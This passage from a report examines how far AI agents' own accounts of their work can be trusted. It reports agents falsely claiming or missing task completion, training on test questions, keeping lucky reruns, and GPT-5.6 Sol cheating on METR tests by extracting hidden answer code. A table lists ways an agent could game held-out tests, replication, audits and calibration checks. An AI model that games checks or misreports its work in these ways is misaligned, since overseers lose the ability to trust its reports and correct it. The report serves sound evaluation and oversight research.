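| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100% | 48.1% |

When GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were wrong mid-task, they mostly named a stage they had already left, as if they had not yet changed anything. GPT-6 Astra was always right mid-task but wrong about half the time once the task was done. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 showed a similar pattern. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra were calculated after the researchers removed some extra formatting around the models' replies. Under the original tag-reading rules, GPT-6 Astra scored zero at every stage, and a system that followed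 those rules would have received no usable report from it.

GPT-6 Astra correctly reported 65 of the 135 finished tasks as complete, an accuracy of 48%. In all the other finished tasks, it named an earlier stage. Across 956 checks on unfinished tasks, it made at most one false claim to have finished, so when it reports that a task is complete, it is almost certainly right. A system that relied on this report to decide when to stop would rarely stop too soon, but it would often keep running after the task was finished. Some of the errors may also reflect disagreement about what counts as complete. In certain tasks the agent should hand the customer over to a person, which completes the task but doesn't solve the customer's problem.

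Wang and colleagues also found that agents' reports could change with the circumstances even when the task stayed the same. In scripted conversations, they removed a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. False claims of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models. They made both changes at once, so either could have caused the rise. An agent that hands over part of its work may count that part as done, in which case anyone relying on its reports would have to check with the other system.

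### Records that the agent doesn't write

*Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) separates what an agent writes from what it does. It analyses the logs of 119 existing runs in which agents trained language models, designed computer chips or tried to break a record for training speed. The software that ran the agents logged every command and its result, so the agents could not rewrite this evidence afterwards.

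A language model extracts the agent's statements and experiments from each log, with an exact quotation for each. A program discards any extract whose quotation doesn't appear in the log. The system then links each statement to the experiments that tested it. Only the result of an experiment can count for or against a statement, so an agent gets no credit for writing about tests it didn't run.

Human auditors reviewed 90 of the model-training runs and found that 11 had trained on test questions or used a forbidden model. This method flagged 10 of the 11 without access to the auditors' findings. It also flagged about a dozen other runs, partly because it looks for more kinds of cheating, such as repeating an experiment and keeping the luckiest result. In the run it missed, the log did not include the script that prepared the training data. Checking a log can therefore work well when someone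 other than the agent writes it, but it cannot detect cheating that the log omits.

For the chip designs and the training-speed record, Shi and colleagues also compared the agents' verdicts on their experiments with the logged results. Of the experiments that agents judged to be improvements, only 16% on the speed task and 29% on chip design had beaten the run's best result so far. This is a strict standard, because an experiment can improve on the version before it without setting a new best.

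The agents' verdicts helped identify real improvements on the speed task but not on chip design. On the speed task, only 1% of the experiments that the agents judged to be no improvement had beaten the best result, so a real gain was far more likely when they reported an improvement. On chip design, experiments without a verdict had beaten the best result 31% of the time, slightly more often than those the agents called improvements.

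Chance explains many of the false wins. On the speed task, running the same program twice changed the result by more than most of the agents' modifications did. The false wins also misled the agents about what to try next, and 60% of their follow-up experiments on that task extended a win that wasn't real.

### Three time horizons for one model

These problems are more pressing for research agents, because people use reports about them to judge how soon AI could speed up its own development. One common measure is a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

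In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended on how METR treated these attempts.

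| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

The same results can give very different success rates depending on how cheating is counted. Suppose, for simplicity, that a model solves three of ten long tasks, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 50% if those tasks are left out. Without cheating, it might have solved none of the four or all of them, so its success rate could have been anything from 30% to 70%. Leaving the four out amounts to assuming that it would have done as well on them as on the rest. In METR's test, leaving out the cheating also removed all the data for several of the long tasks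 that matter most, which is why the interval is so wide.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The 11.3-hour figure could be too low if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly, or too high if METR missed some of the cheating. METR instead used the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI supplied to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Although METR ran the test as an outside evaluator, it still had to rely partly on the developer's evidence.

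OpenAI also had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says this review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change the report's conclusions. It still advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on private information.

### How much research an AI leads

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale, which runs from 0 for no AI involvement to 5 for full autonomy. At level 3, the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and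 more than 90% was at level 3 or above, with none at level 5.

The ratings came from Claude. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal messages and documents. Claude investigated how people and AI had carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. Staff presumably wrote some of these documents, so the evidence isn't only Claude's account of itself. But if both copies tend to give the AI too much credit, using a separate copy to assign the level won't correct that bias.

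A small grading bias would have a large effect because so much of the work is just below the cutoff. Suppose 15% of the work was really at level 4 and 75% at level 3. If the grader rated one in seven level 3 tasks as level 4, the index would be about 26%. But such a bias could not easily explain the rise since February. If level 3 work was already common then, the same grader would have rated some of it as level 4, and the index would not have been below 1%. A change in how staff write up their work might explain some of the rise.

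People could check the index by rating a random sample of the tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic thinks other laboratories could produce the same index from their own data, with a third party to validate it. Surveying staff may not be enough. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) cites research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

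Even a perfectly accurate index would measure who does the work, not what the work achieves. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) looked at the results. They gave AI agents the main research questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work. The agents did all the engineering without human help but could not make substantial progress towards answering the questions.

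The agents couldn't find the answers online because the papers weren't public, and the graders had spent months on the same question. But experts who have already answered a question may undervalue a different approach to it, and two papers are far too few to estimate how often agents fail. The result is compatible with Anthropic's index, since an AI could lead a quarter of a laboratory's tasks, most of them engineering, and still be poor at deciding which experiment would answer a research question.

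### Choosing an external check

No single external check is cheap, quick and hard to game.

| Check | Cost | Delay | How an agent could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tasks | High to write, low to run | Minutes to days | Find the hidden answers, or submit many versions until one is lucky |
| Replication | At least one rerun for each claim | Up to as long as the original work | Leave a mistake in the code that others rerun |
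| Outcomes in the world | Low if the data exist, high for a trial | Days to years | Raise the number in a way that helps nobody |
| Calibration of self-reports | Low, once the true outcomes are known | As long as the outcomes take | Give the same cautious probability every time |
| Random audits | Expert time for each case | Hours to weeks | Predict which cases auditors will pick, or hide faults they don't look for |

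Held-out tasks are tests that the agent doesn't see while working. The library's maintainers could withhold 100 files from the agent and time every new version on them. They would find out within minutes if the agent had only made its own sample file load faster. Park and Choi cite a benchmark on which the gap between agents' scores on visible and hidden tests grows steeply with task length, so hidden tests matter most for long projects.

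A held-out test becomes less reliable with repeated use, even if the agent never sees it. Suppose a test has 100 questions and an agent submits 1,000 versions of a program, each of which has an even chance of getting any question right. The best version will score about 66, although none is better than the others. The maintainers can slow this by giving the agent less feedback. In Park and Choi's pilot, doing so barely changed the final result. The agent averaged 110 sign-ups when told only whether its change had been accepted, and 113 when also told the number of sign-ups.

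Replication is the natural check when luck is the main worry. Suppose 16% of an agent's claimed improvements are real, as on the training-speed task, and a fresh run confirms 80% of the real ones and 10% of the false ones. Then about 60% of the claims that pass one rerun are real, rising to about 92% of those that pass two. AI systems could do much of this work. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models reproduced about 20% of published results in 2024 when given the original code and data, and reached the top of that benchmark fifteen months later. But rerunning the same code repeats its mistakes. If the library agent's timing script loads each file twice, every rerun will confirm the false result, and somebody would have to write a new script to find the error.

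Real-world outcomes are the closest measure of what people want, but they are slow and noisy. Park and Choi's simulator gave an instant, exact count, whereas measuring results on a real site would mean waiting for visitors and then allowing for chance. A rule that accepts only measured gains would reject many small improvements by chance. It would also block work whose benefits come later, such as tidying the code to make the next change easier. An agent can also raise a count such as sign-ups by removing a useful safeguard, without interfering with the counting.

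An agent's reports become more useful if it has to state its confidence and someone later compares that confidence with the outcome. Jack Clark's newsletter describes a benchmark that does this for a materials experiment. The agent designs tests of an unknown material, using a simulator that may be wrong, and reports each property with a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The benchmark has the exact values and scores the ranges with a proper scoring rule, which gives the agent its best expected score when it reports its actual uncertainty. A range loses points if it is very wide, or if it is narrow and misses the true value.

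A calibrated report isn't necessarily informative. In the sign-up experiment, 44% of the changes helped, so an agent that gave every change a 44% chance of helping would have been perfectly calibrated. The average squared error of its forecasts would be 0.25, much better than the 0.56 it would get for claiming certainty every time. But neither set of forecasts would help anyone choose between changes, because both give every change the same probability. For that, the agent would also have to give higher probabilities to the changes that help.

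Random audits can reveal how often the other evidence is wrong. Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents looks for the worst cases instead. According to Mint, automated systems flag about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further checks and pass about 50 of the highest-priority ones to people. This is a sensible way to find serious problems that the systems can detect, but it can't show how many they miss, because people see only the cases the systems selected.

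If auditors check 50 randomly chosen records and find no problems, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of all records have the kind of problem they looked for. With 300 clean records, the limit falls to about 1%. Random audits therefore measure common faults well but often miss very rare ones. The agent must not know in advance which work the auditors will pick, and the auditors need evidence from outside the record, or they will miss the same problems the judge misses.

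The maintainers could combine several of these checks, starting with the easiest. They could time every version on the hidden files, rerun the apparent improvements on other computers, and each month visit the users affected by 60 randomly chosen changes. If 20 of the 60 had helped, the true share would probably lie between about 21% and 45%. This estimate is rough, but it doesn't depend on the agent's log.
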